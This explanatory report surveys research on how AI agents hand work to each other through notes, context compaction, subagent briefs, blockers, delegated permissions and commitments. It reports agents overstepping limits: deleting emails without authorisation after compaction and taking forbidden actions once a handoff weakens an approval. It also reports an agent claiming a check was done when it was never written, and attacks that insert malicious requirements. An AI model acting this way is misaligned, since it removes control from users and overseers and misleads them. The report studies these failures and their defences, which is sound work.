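The notes show that the chains fell short by rarely reaching new conclusions, though they preserved existing ones well. Sol's Relay notes stated 30% of a world's facts correctly after the first life and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. A correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The loss also depended on how long a world took to learn. Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that its Memory agent solved within two lives,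 and about one mark in those that took more than four lives or that it never solved.

Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only when an agent can compare several agents' runs. Suppose every order from a customer whose postcode begins with zero fails in the shop's new system. Three agents work on the system in turn, and each sees one failed order, tries again with a different customer and succeeds. None has reason to think the postcode matters, so none writes it down. A fourth agent could spot the pattern if it had all three traces, but not from the latest note alone.

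Liu tried to improve the notes by changing the instructions to the writer. Sol scored 1.57 with a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.65 with the plain request. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95 and plain notes scored 2.48. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note raised the score only to 1.98. More space helped much more. A plain note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, probably because it had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

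A fixed format can remind an agent to pass on what it knows, but an "open questions" field stays empty if the agent hasn't noticed a question. KC and Budathoki's note partly avoids this problem because software fills in some of the fields, and it can copy a test result even if the agent doesn't see that the result is important. Liu's ledger had no such fields, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped. The experiment also used small artificial games, its code isn't public, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work would be as large.

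The result suggests that the missing infrastructure has more to do with the storage behind a note than with the note's form. In KC and Budathoki's study, every note came from a complete log and passed through one handoff, so the study could not measure how much information repeated compression loses. In a chain of handoffs, the most helpful shared service would keep the original record and give it to whoever writes the next note.

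### When an agent summarises its own work

The same loss can occur without a second agent. When a long job fills an agent's context window, software usually has a model summarise the history and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. Compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same things, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and remove details the agent still needs.

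In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much shortening an agent's history harms its performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve recent models cut the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the result. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The test was severe because the agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so a run that recovered slowly counted as a failure.

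The outcome depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, the findings existed only in the history, and success fell from 53% after an early cut to 35% after a late one. In programming, the edits remained in the files, and success rose from 64% to 86%. When Chen and colleagues ran the programming tasks with the files but no summary, the agent solved 67% after an early cut, slightly more than with a summary. After a late cut it solved 72%, 14 points less than with a summary. Files preserve the results of earlier work but not the alternatives the agent rejected or the steps it had planned.

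Besides omitting information, some summaries presented a guess as an established finding. This fault appeared in 57% of the runs that ended early and wrongly and in 46% of those that ran out of actions. When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated finished work more often, by 18 percentage points. These associations among failed runs don't prove that the faults caused the failures, but they fit an objection in *Beyond Compaction* (2026) that an agent cannot detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. KC and Budathoki's instruction to verify the handoff helps only with statements that the successor can check against the files.

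Saving the original record doesn't help unless someone uses it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Across three long benchmarks, this worked no better than an ordinary summary. When GPT-5.3-Codex tried to replicate research papers, its score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The writer in Liu's Compaction relay had the record in front of it each time it wrote a note, but these agents could ignore the file. They also had most of their progress on disk already, so they had less to recover. The paper-replication test covered only three papers with two runs each, so it could easily have missed small differences between methods.

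Which model wrote the summary mattered more in these tests. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's replication score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not measurably drop. A small summariser that works for one agent may therefore fail for another. Salle and colleagues also found that summaries lose instructions about how to work far more often than they lose descriptions of what to build. This loss matters most when the instructions are binding.

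### Briefing a subagent

An orchestrator's brief describes work that hasn't started, so the orchestrator can easily put guesses into it. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested this with questions that each asked for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books. They compared a single agent that searched the web for all the facts with an orchestrator that had no web access and had to send each one to a subagent that could search. They used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

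For facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. For later facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrated system 66%. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89% as a single agent to 35% in the orchestrated system, on economic growth rates for 2025. One cause was false detail in the briefs. An orchestrator looking for the year of a new book, *The Calamity Club*, assumed it was a film and told the subagent to find its release year. The single agent could have made the same wrong guess, but it would have seen the search results itself.

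Information was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator. One subagent could not open the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Stojanovska and colleagues then instructed subagents to report such failures, but accuracy improved little. Another orchestrator received a book's correct year, 2016, and rejected it because it assumed the year was 2022. No report format would have corrected that mistake, although a link to the source might have led the orchestrator to reconsider.

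Developers' instructions mostly address omissions. Anthropic advises giving each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly recommends that every brief state the exact question, the permitted files and tools, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The system prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, requires every brief to be self-contained. It also requires the orchestrator to resume an existing subagent when one already has the relevant context, which avoids a new handoff. Claude Code offers a similar option called a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation instead of starting fresh.

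A more specialised system passes on the negative results that summaries tend to lose. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate mathematical proofs into a language a computer can check. Along with its instructions, a subagent can receive a list of statements known to be false, each with a counterexample, and a memo of useful theorems an earlier agent found. The new agent then doesn't have to search for those theorems again or try to prove a false statement. The paper is the builders' account of their own design and doesn't measure how much the extra notes helped.

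*The Harness Effect* (2026) describes subagents that return a summary of limited length to the orchestrator, with citations kept separate, so the orchestrator can trace a statement to its source without reading everything the subagent read. Even so, delegation was reliable only with the two strongest models tested, which scored about 0.85 on it, while the fast, cheap models scored below 0.5.

### Passing on only artifacts

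Some developers have removed the free-form note. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for engineering simulations in which agents hand work to each other only through artifacts, which are files whose layout the developers fixed in advance. One agent questions an engineer about the task and writes a problem specification, with any drawings and data attached. A planning agent turns this into a simulation plan, in which each step states an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. An execution agent then builds the simulation from the plan. It never receives the specification or the earlier conversations, so each step in the plan has to be complete.

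The design also avoids writing summaries from summaries. Whenever the execution agent starts to generate, verify or repair a step, the software discards the agent's conversation and builds a new context from the current step and an inventory of the simulation so far. A program makes that inventory directly from the simulation file. Scripts and diagnoses from failed attempts stay on disk, where the agent can look them up. Each new context started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000 as the agent worked, even in a run with more than 1,100 model calls.

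MarkovSim ran six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference answer. Eight faults passed the checks on their own step and entered the simulation. In two cases, the plan had left out a detail that a later step needed, and the agent added it. In one of the failed runs, two steps used different units. Each step was sound on its own, and the mismatch appeared only when the agent extracted the results. The agent then damaged the simulation while trying to repair it. Lei and colleagues conclude that such a system needs automatic checks across steps, which no plan for an individual step can provide.

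The results show that agents can complete long jobs without passing each other free-form notes, but they don't show that the fixed layout was responsible. Lei and colleagues didn't compare it with any other kind of handoff. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also stood in for the engineer and corrected the work at 27 of 134 reviews. The subject also suits a fixed form. Every simulation of this kind has a geometry, materials, loads and supports, so developers can list the necessary fields before they know the particular task. In Liu's worlds, an agent would have had to discover the rules before it could say which fields the note needed.

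## Passing on constraints and responsibility

A handoff note also has to list what the next agent must not do yet. The next agent can often recover a missing fact from the files, but nothing in the shop's code shows that the database administrator still has to approve a change to customer records. If the note omits that condition, the agent has no reason to look for it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before the software compacted its history into a summary. A scripted message then asked it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including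 28 of the 30 with deletions.

Salle and colleagues examined real programming sessions and found that summaries lost such instructions six times more often than they lost descriptions of what to build. Wang and colleagues planted similar instructions in long histories, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% on average. When the researchers extracted the instructions first, stored them separately and attached them to the finished summary, more than 90% remained.

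A rule can remain in the prompt or the summary and still fail to govern the action that matters. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Alongside the repeated instruction, the agent had a summary that could describe the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this loss of force "constraint drift".

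### How "must" becomes "maybe"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows one such rule through a handoff. A team of agents must send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline, and policy requires a security review before anyone shares it externally. The reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing, marks this as a blocker and recommends requesting it. The handoff note still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards that shouldn't delay the summary. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks for the summary to be sent anyway.

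Nobody granted approval between the review and the send. The last agent could see from the note that approval was missing, so a check for omitted facts would have passed the note. But the note no longer made approval a condition of sending.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. For the shop's customer records, they might read:

- Stop status: no agent may change the records yet.
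- Unmet prerequisite: approval for this particular change.
- Responsible authority: the database administrator.
- Permitted fallback: test the change on a copy of the data and request approval.

Handoff instructions in current software are less detailed. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex CLI, uses to request a handoff summary. A single line covers "important context, constraints, or user preferences". The instruction doesn't mention who can lift a constraint or what the successor may do until then, so the summarising model decides whether to include either.

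### The blocker experiment

Sun and colleagues invented company tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, to measure how often blockers stop being treated as binding. For each task, they specified in advance which actions were forbidden, who could permit them and what an agent could do instead. One model call reviewed the full record and identified the blocker, a second wrote the handoff, and a third, the executor, chose an action. The executor received the goal and the handoff, but not the full policy or the actual approval status.

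The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every episode, so later failures came from the handoff or the executor. Sun and colleagues varied the conditions under which the second call wrote the handoff, and counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff omitted essential parts of it or turned it into a caveat. The table gives seven of these conditions.

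| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
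| Compressed it but kept its fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Summarising over several hops damaged the most blockers, but deferring the approval to someone else led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This is probably because a deferral can give the executor a reason to proceed, whereas a summary tends to leave gaps. In one deferral, an earlier memory note came to look like an authorisation, and the duty to get the real one passed to the executor without being assigned to anyone by name.

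The last row of the table is the best evidence here for a fixed form. KC and Budathoki found that structured notes about half-finished code were no better overall than free summaries, but a form may be more useful for reporting a blocker because the same four fields recur from task to task. Sun and colleagues' compression methods also differed in ways other than the form, so the fields can't explain the whole gap between 97.2% and 27.8%.

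### Repairing the note and restraining the agent

Sun and colleagues next ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time and recognised the blocker 6.2% of the time. With all four fields restored, forbidden actions fell to 0% and recognition rose to 99.2%.

A related test restored one field at a time in freshly written handoffs. Adding only the prerequisite, which identified the missing approval, reduced forbidden actions slightly, from 81.2% to 73.4%. Adding only the stop status, which indicated that the executor had to stop, reduced them to 0%. The other fields matter more later, when an agent has to find someone who can give the approval, but the experiment ended with the executor's first choice and so did not test this.

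An authorization check gave nearly the same final result without repairing the notes. When Sun and colleagues instructed the executors to check for visible authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter instructions, or the result of a simulated permission lookup, brought them to 0%. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged, because the check changed only how the executors responded to them. A developer who tests only the final action will miss this damage, which can still mislead other agents. If the shop's release agent makes the check and stops, a planning agent that reads the same note without checking may still schedule the release as though the approval were a formality.

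The experiment has several limits. The tasks were synthetic, and in the multi-hop conditions one model wrote the whole chain in a single response. Sun and colleagues also told the executors to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. An obedient executor would therefore go ahead once a blocker had become a caveat, and stop once the full repair had replaced the recommended action with the permitted fallback. The rates show what can happen when a note is the successor's only authority, and they probably overstate the danger for agents that can look up the policy themselves. They also do not show how often agents weaken blockers without the pressures the researchers introduced.

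The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode weakened 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. In a smaller validation test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning weakened 2.9%. Better models may therefore solve part of the problem without any change to the form.

### Requirements that a program can check

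Developers can also enforce constraints outside the executor. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had an orchestrator quote each of the user's requirements word for word and translate it into a condition that a program could test. The program discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the request. It then digitally signed the list of conditions, so that later changes could be detected, and checked the agents' final decision against every condition. If the decision broke one, the agents had one chance to fix it before the system refused to act.

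The tasks were again synthetic, and the main model was the small Qwen3-8B. The signed list reduced the share of attacked runs that ended in a violation from 69.4% to 9.0%. On the same runs, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model doing the checking caught 59.0%.

The signature protects only what the orchestrator wrote before signing. When the researchers inserted one malicious line before signing, violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Google's gemma-4-12b. All of these violations began with a list that was already wrong. An extra check before signing blocked all the inserted lines, but it also refused 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B. Without an attacker, two of the three main models did slightly worse with signed lists than with ordinary structured notes, though the researchers didn't test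 whether the difference was due to chance.

Rules can also change after a handoff. Li and colleagues propose giving every safety rule an identifier, a scope, a version number and an expiry date, and checking each critical action against the current set. An agent then couldn't use an outdated note to justify an action that a new rule forbids. Their paper is mainly a proposal, and its guarantee assumes that a program can correctly predict what each action will do.

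### Who owns the task before anyone accepts it

The riskiest condition in Sun and colleagues' experiment was also a failure of responsibility, because the handoff left the approval to a later agent without specifying whose job it was. A handoff has to transfer responsibility as well as information. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* defines a hospital hand-off as a transfer of both patient information and accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that delegating a task to AI agents means assigning responsibility and authority along with the work.

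Suppose the shop's server agent hands the job of converting old addresses to the release agent at four o'clock, and the release agent doesn't read the message until six. If responsibility passes when the message is sent, nobody looks after the job for two hours, and nobody ever will look after it if the message gets lost. If responsibility passes only when the release agent accepts the job, the server agent is still responsible in the meantime and can send a reminder or find another agent to take over.

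The second rule requires an explicit acknowledgement, since silence could mean that the release agent has accepted, refused or crashed. The acknowledgement can also get lost, leaving each agent believing it owns the conversion. A shared record with exactly one named owner settles who owns the conversion, provided both agents check the record before they act.

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the receiving agent reads the task, judges whether it can do it, and decides whether to accept. If it accepts, it may write a plan and record the task's initial state. The design stores messages on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, but agents within one company could use an ordinary database instead.

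Tomašev and colleagues would settle more before the work starts, including how often the successor reports and which backup agent takes over if the successor misses a checkpoint. They also warn that an agent may accept almost any instruction, and they borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. In a long chain, each agent may pass on an ambiguous request because it breaks no hard rule. An acceptance therefore means more if the successor must state which blockers it is taking over and who will resolve each one.

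### Limits on delegated permissions

An agent that accepts a task also needs permission to carry it out. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates lasting ownership from temporary delegation. In its example, Alice owns an agent and is accountable for it. She gives it a credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically.

Besides time limits, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that agents can pass on only a fixed number of times, that need the approval of several people, or that apply only under certain conditions, such as within one region. It focuses on access to resources because controlling access to a database is easier than controlling everything an agent might do.

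Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating part of its task pass on only the permissions that part requires, a rule known as privilege attenuation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) expresses a similar rule with a graph of people, agents and tools, in which each edge is an act of delegation and the authority passed along it must stay within the delegator's own. For example, the shop's server agent may be allowed to read and change customer records until Friday. If it asks a subagent to count the records without a country, the subagent needs only read-only access to one table. Li and colleagues warn that without an enforced limit, permission to inspect a system can turn into permission to edit it as the task moves between agents.

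Such limits make a blocker less dependent on its wording. If the company's file system blocks the vendor summary from being sent until the security team has recorded its approval, the successor can't send it early, even if a note calls the approval a formality. The access rule works only if someone has set it up for that action beforehand, and it won't help the successor understand why the summary was blocked.

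### Responsibility along a chain

Chains of delegation make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. Suppose agent A delegates a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, B must check C's work and give A a signed record of that check along with the result. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B can seek compensation from C under their agreement.

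For longer chains they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for renewed authority. They caution against asking too often, because people who receive constant requests start to approve them without reading. They also warn against adding a person who has no real control over the outcome and is there only to take the blame.

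Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment. Their liability rules make most sense between companies, where a contract can require one party to pay another. The shop's three agents belong to one company, so holding one liable to another would achieve little. The signed records would still help a developer find which agent dropped the condition, but the developer or another named employee would have to take responsibility for the error.

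### A handoff protocol from hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and researchers have measured what happens when they do so in a fixed form. I-PASS is a widely used protocol named after its five parts:

- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver

In the last step, called read-back, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

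*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of I-PASS, a handoff protocol, for trainee doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals. The researchers recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the protocol, and then recorded errors for another six. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
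|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, both statistically significant changes. The rate of unpreventable harm did not change significantly, as one would expect if the new handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

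The before-and-after design can't rule out other causes. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, but the two physicians who classified each suspected error did not. The programme also included workshops, practice sessions, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't isolate the effect of the form or the read-back. At three of the nine hospitals, handoffs improved but error rates did not change significantly.

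A later study also found that handoffs improved more clearly than outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine targeted elements were still notably better after 18 months, but readmissions did not differ significantly. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the difficulty of keeping doctors to the protocol the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

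Parts of I-PASS carry over to AI agents easily. Its contingency plans serve much the same purpose as the permitted fallback in a blocker, and software can reject any note with an empty field, so developers needn't rely on each agent to remember to fill in every one. I-PASS's training and supervision have no exact equivalent for agents. Developers can write instructions and test agents against them, but the tests would have to measure whether the agents make fewer errors, because the hospital results come from people who had practised the protocol together.

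Read-back needs the most adaptation. A language model can repeat a note accurately and still act against it. In Sun and colleagues' example, the executor acknowledged the missing approval and then requested the send. A more useful read-back would have the successor state which actions it may not take yet and who can lift the restriction. A program would have to check the answer, since the predecessor may no longer be running when it arrives. The program should compare the answer with the reviewer's original finding, because a successor that received a weakened note can still repeat it accurately.

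## Commitments: when agents settle who does what

Commitments let agents that work at the same time plan around work that nobody has done yet, which they must do in addition to using handoff notes about work already done. For example, the shop's server agent might promise the page agent at nine in the morning to supply the list of addresses by noon in a stated format.

The promise helps the page agent but restricts the server agent. By eleven the server agent may have found a better format, and it then has to choose between keeping its promise and using that format. Committing earlier gives partners more time to build on the commitment, but the agent has less information when it commits. Researchers studied this trade-off decades before anyone built agents from language models.

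### What team members must tell each other

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argues that a group needs more than a common goal to be a team. Two drivers heading for the same town form a convoy only if each would tell the other before turning off.

Their joint intention theory captures the difference with a "joint persistent goal". In simplified form, agents have such a goal when they mutually believe three things:

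- They have not achieved the goal yet.
- They all want to achieve it.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each of them will either keep working towards it or, having privately reached one of those conclusions, try to let the others know.

Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The third condition creates a duty that an agent working alone doesn't have. Suppose the shop's owner cancels the new address system and tells only the server agent. The server agent can stop programming, but it must still tell the page agent, which would otherwise keep working on the cancelled system.

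Tambe built these duties into a system called STEAM, described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). His simulated helicopter pilots had previously followed coordination rules written for particular situations, and the pilots failed in situations the rules didn't cover. In one case a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM gave every pilot the same general rules for starting a joint task, ending it, and reorganising the team when a member could no longer do its part. Tambe reused these rules in simulations of transport missions and football, so they count as coordination infrastructure.

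Telling partners everything would cost too much, so a STEAM agent weighs each message before sending it. Roughly, it informs its teammates when

chance that they don't already know × cost of the resulting failure > cost of the message.

The theory assumes that partners have good reason to believe an agent's report. That assumption is less safe for language models, which sometimes report finishing work they haven't done.

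### Reasons to commit late

Planning programs have long used a principle called least commitment, which means leaving a choice open until something forces it. Sacerdoti illustrated it in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975) with the job of painting a ceiling and a ladder. A planner that fixes the order at random may put the ladder first, leaving it too wet to climb when the ceiling needs painting. A planner that leaves the order open can detect the conflict and put the ceiling first, without undoing anything.

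An agent can leave a choice open without harm while no other agent's plan depends on it. The server agent can name its internal functions at any time, but the page agent can't do much until it has the format of the address list. An agent can therefore decide most of its own work late and still commit early to the few choices its partners depend on.

Even those commitments need not be absolute. Sandholm and Lesser, in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001), analysed contracts that either party can leave by paying a penalty agreed in advance. Suppose a broken promise would cause the page agent two hours of rework, and the penalty is set to match that loss. The server agent would then break its promise if it needed the time to fix a fault that would otherwise waste five hours, but not to save itself half an hour. They showed that such contracts can leave both parties better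 off on average than binding ones, and can enable deals that neither party would accept without a way to withdraw. A self-interested agent may delay leaving in the hope that the other party leaves first and pays the penalty, but the contracts can still be worthwhile.

A penalty for withdrawing from a commitment helps only if the partner learns of the withdrawal in time. Otherwise, the partner keeps relying on work that will never arrive, even if the agent is later penalized.

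### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can make and keep commitments to each other. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents start from the same open-source program. Each has one feature to add and can't see the description of the other's feature. The agents work in separate copies of the program, for up to 100 actions each, and can message each other in ordinary language at any time. When both have stopped, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

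The tasks come from 12 code libraries in four programming languages. Eight of the researchers wrote the features and tests, and the average feature changes only about 52 lines. They also wrote combined solutions that pass all the tests, to confirm that the features can coexist. Even so, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks. To avoid failing pairs over trivial conflicts, the software first tries a standard merge, then tries one that keeps both sides' text, and finally uses a small AI model to resolve simple conflicts.

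For comparison, a single agent received both features. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent. The 30% in their abstract is the average fall in success across models, relative to a single agent. Calculated from the counts, the fall is larger, at 46% for all five models together. The researchers' calculation, which adjusts for task difficulty, gives 41%. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

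Pairs can succeed when the features are split between them. In the version of their paper for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Weak programming doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could complete its own feature alone.

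In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as the two-agent design suggests, the rate would fall somewhat even if coordination got no worse, because more features would have to pass. If each feature passed or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, as expected if agents also interfered with each other more, but the tasks came from only three groups of related features.

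### Early plans and what they left out

When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 for other pairs) and sent more plans per question (about 2, compared with 1.3).

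These are correlations. The instructions already told every agent to share its approach early and give exact line ranges, so an agent that didn't may have been worse at following instructions in general, which could cause conflicts by itself. Khatua and colleagues describe one change that comes closer to an experiment. Under early versions of the instructions, many agents didn't coordinate until they had started programming. After the researchers explained that software would merge the two branches, most agents coordinated while planning. The researchers still describe the overall benefit of improving the instructions as marginal.

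Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded 17.1% of the time with messages and 17.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. With a standard merge alone, messages did help GPT-5, raising its success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. The advantage disappeared once the other two merging methods had resolved simple conflicts and both rates had risen to 27.9%, so software could do afterwards much of what the agents achieved by talking.

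Software could not ensure that the agents agreed on what the code meant. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the second's reversed the order. Both options belonged in the same line of code. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, and agreed on exactly which lines each would edit.

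The first agent correctly set its option to treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default. The second agent added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, but reported the opposite default for the first agent's option. The pair failed the task. Neither noticed the contradiction, because they had discussed where to make the changes and hardly mentioned what the option should do.

The case shows a limit of early commitment. A promise to edit only lines 1161 to 1230 is clear, early and easy to keep, but a partner whose code depends on the default value needs a promise about that value. In the shop example, the server agent could likewise keep a promise not to touch the page agent's files and still return addresses in a format the page can't read.

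### Why pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation, 42%.** One agent clearly explained what it was doing, and its partner carried on as though that work wouldn't exist. In one run, both agents described their changes to the same module in advance, but the first wrote its code without allowing for the second's.
- **Commitment, 32%.** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never made an agreement that either could verify. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done with a tick. The merged code contained no such check.
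- **Communication, 26%.** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never received an answer, so both continued on their own assumptions.

Joint intention theory helps most with the last group, since it requires agents to share what they know. It helps less with the first group, where the agent shared its plan but its partner didn't act on it. In another run, one agent said it had renamed a function and changed it to accept several files instead of one. Its partner replied that it would continue from the version it could see, and the merged program crashed because it treated a list of files as a single file name.

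Assigning causes this way requires judgement, and the groups overlap. For example, a partner may ignore a plan because earlier messages were vague. The commitment group also includes agreements that were impossible to check, so fewer than 32% of the failures may have involved a broken promise. The researchers judged 50 runs, all by models that developers have since replaced.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that part of the problem lies in training, though they didn't test this. Developers train models to demand evidence before accepting a claim, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But in *CooperBench* an agent couldn't inspect its partner's copy of the code, so it could only take the partner's word or disregard it.

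### Promises a partner can check

They propose remedies that would replace some of that trust with evidence. An agent could paste the line of code that declares its function's name, inputs and default values. In the grouping task, two such lines would have exposed the contradictory defaults at once. Agents could also agree on exactly where one would insert code into the other's work, and test the combined program before declaring it safe.

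Successful pairs occasionally did something similar without instructions. They confirmed the division of work with each other, reserved exact line ranges, or offered the partner a choice between fully specified plans. Khatua and colleagues hope training can make this behaviour reliable, and they told Stanford HAI that better prompting won't be enough.

Later tests by the benchmark's developers, published under the name CooperBench, suggest that what the agents can see also matters. The *team harness ablation report* gives results for pairs of GPT-5.5 agents on 50 of the tasks. Some pairs could exchange code through git, a tool for tracking and merging changes. Others worked as a lead and a member, with a shared list for claiming tasks and a shared folder for drafts and code.

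| Arrangement | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Two agents with shared git | 28 |
| Lead and member | 31 |
| Lead and member, no task list | 20 |
| Lead and member, no shared folder | 15 |
| Lead and member, no request-and-reply protocol | 35 |

The newer model's pairs solved about 46% fewer tasks than one agent when they had only messages, much like the pairs in the original study, but did about as well as one agent when they had access to each other's code. In the lead-and-member team, the shared folder and the task list had the largest effects. The folder let the lead inspect a partner's work, and the list recorded who had claimed each part. A formal protocol for requests and replies brought no measurable benefit. These results fit a narrower version of the claim about missing infrastructure, that agents need shared records of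 the work more than rules for talking about it.

Each arrangement had only one run, so small differences mean little. In another run on the same 50 tasks, one agent solved 27 and a pair with git solved 25, reversing the order in the table. On the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) reports success rates of 51% for pairs with git, 56% for one agent and 61% for a team of a lead and a member. In a separate comparison, CooperBench (2026) found the team ahead of one agent by only two percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

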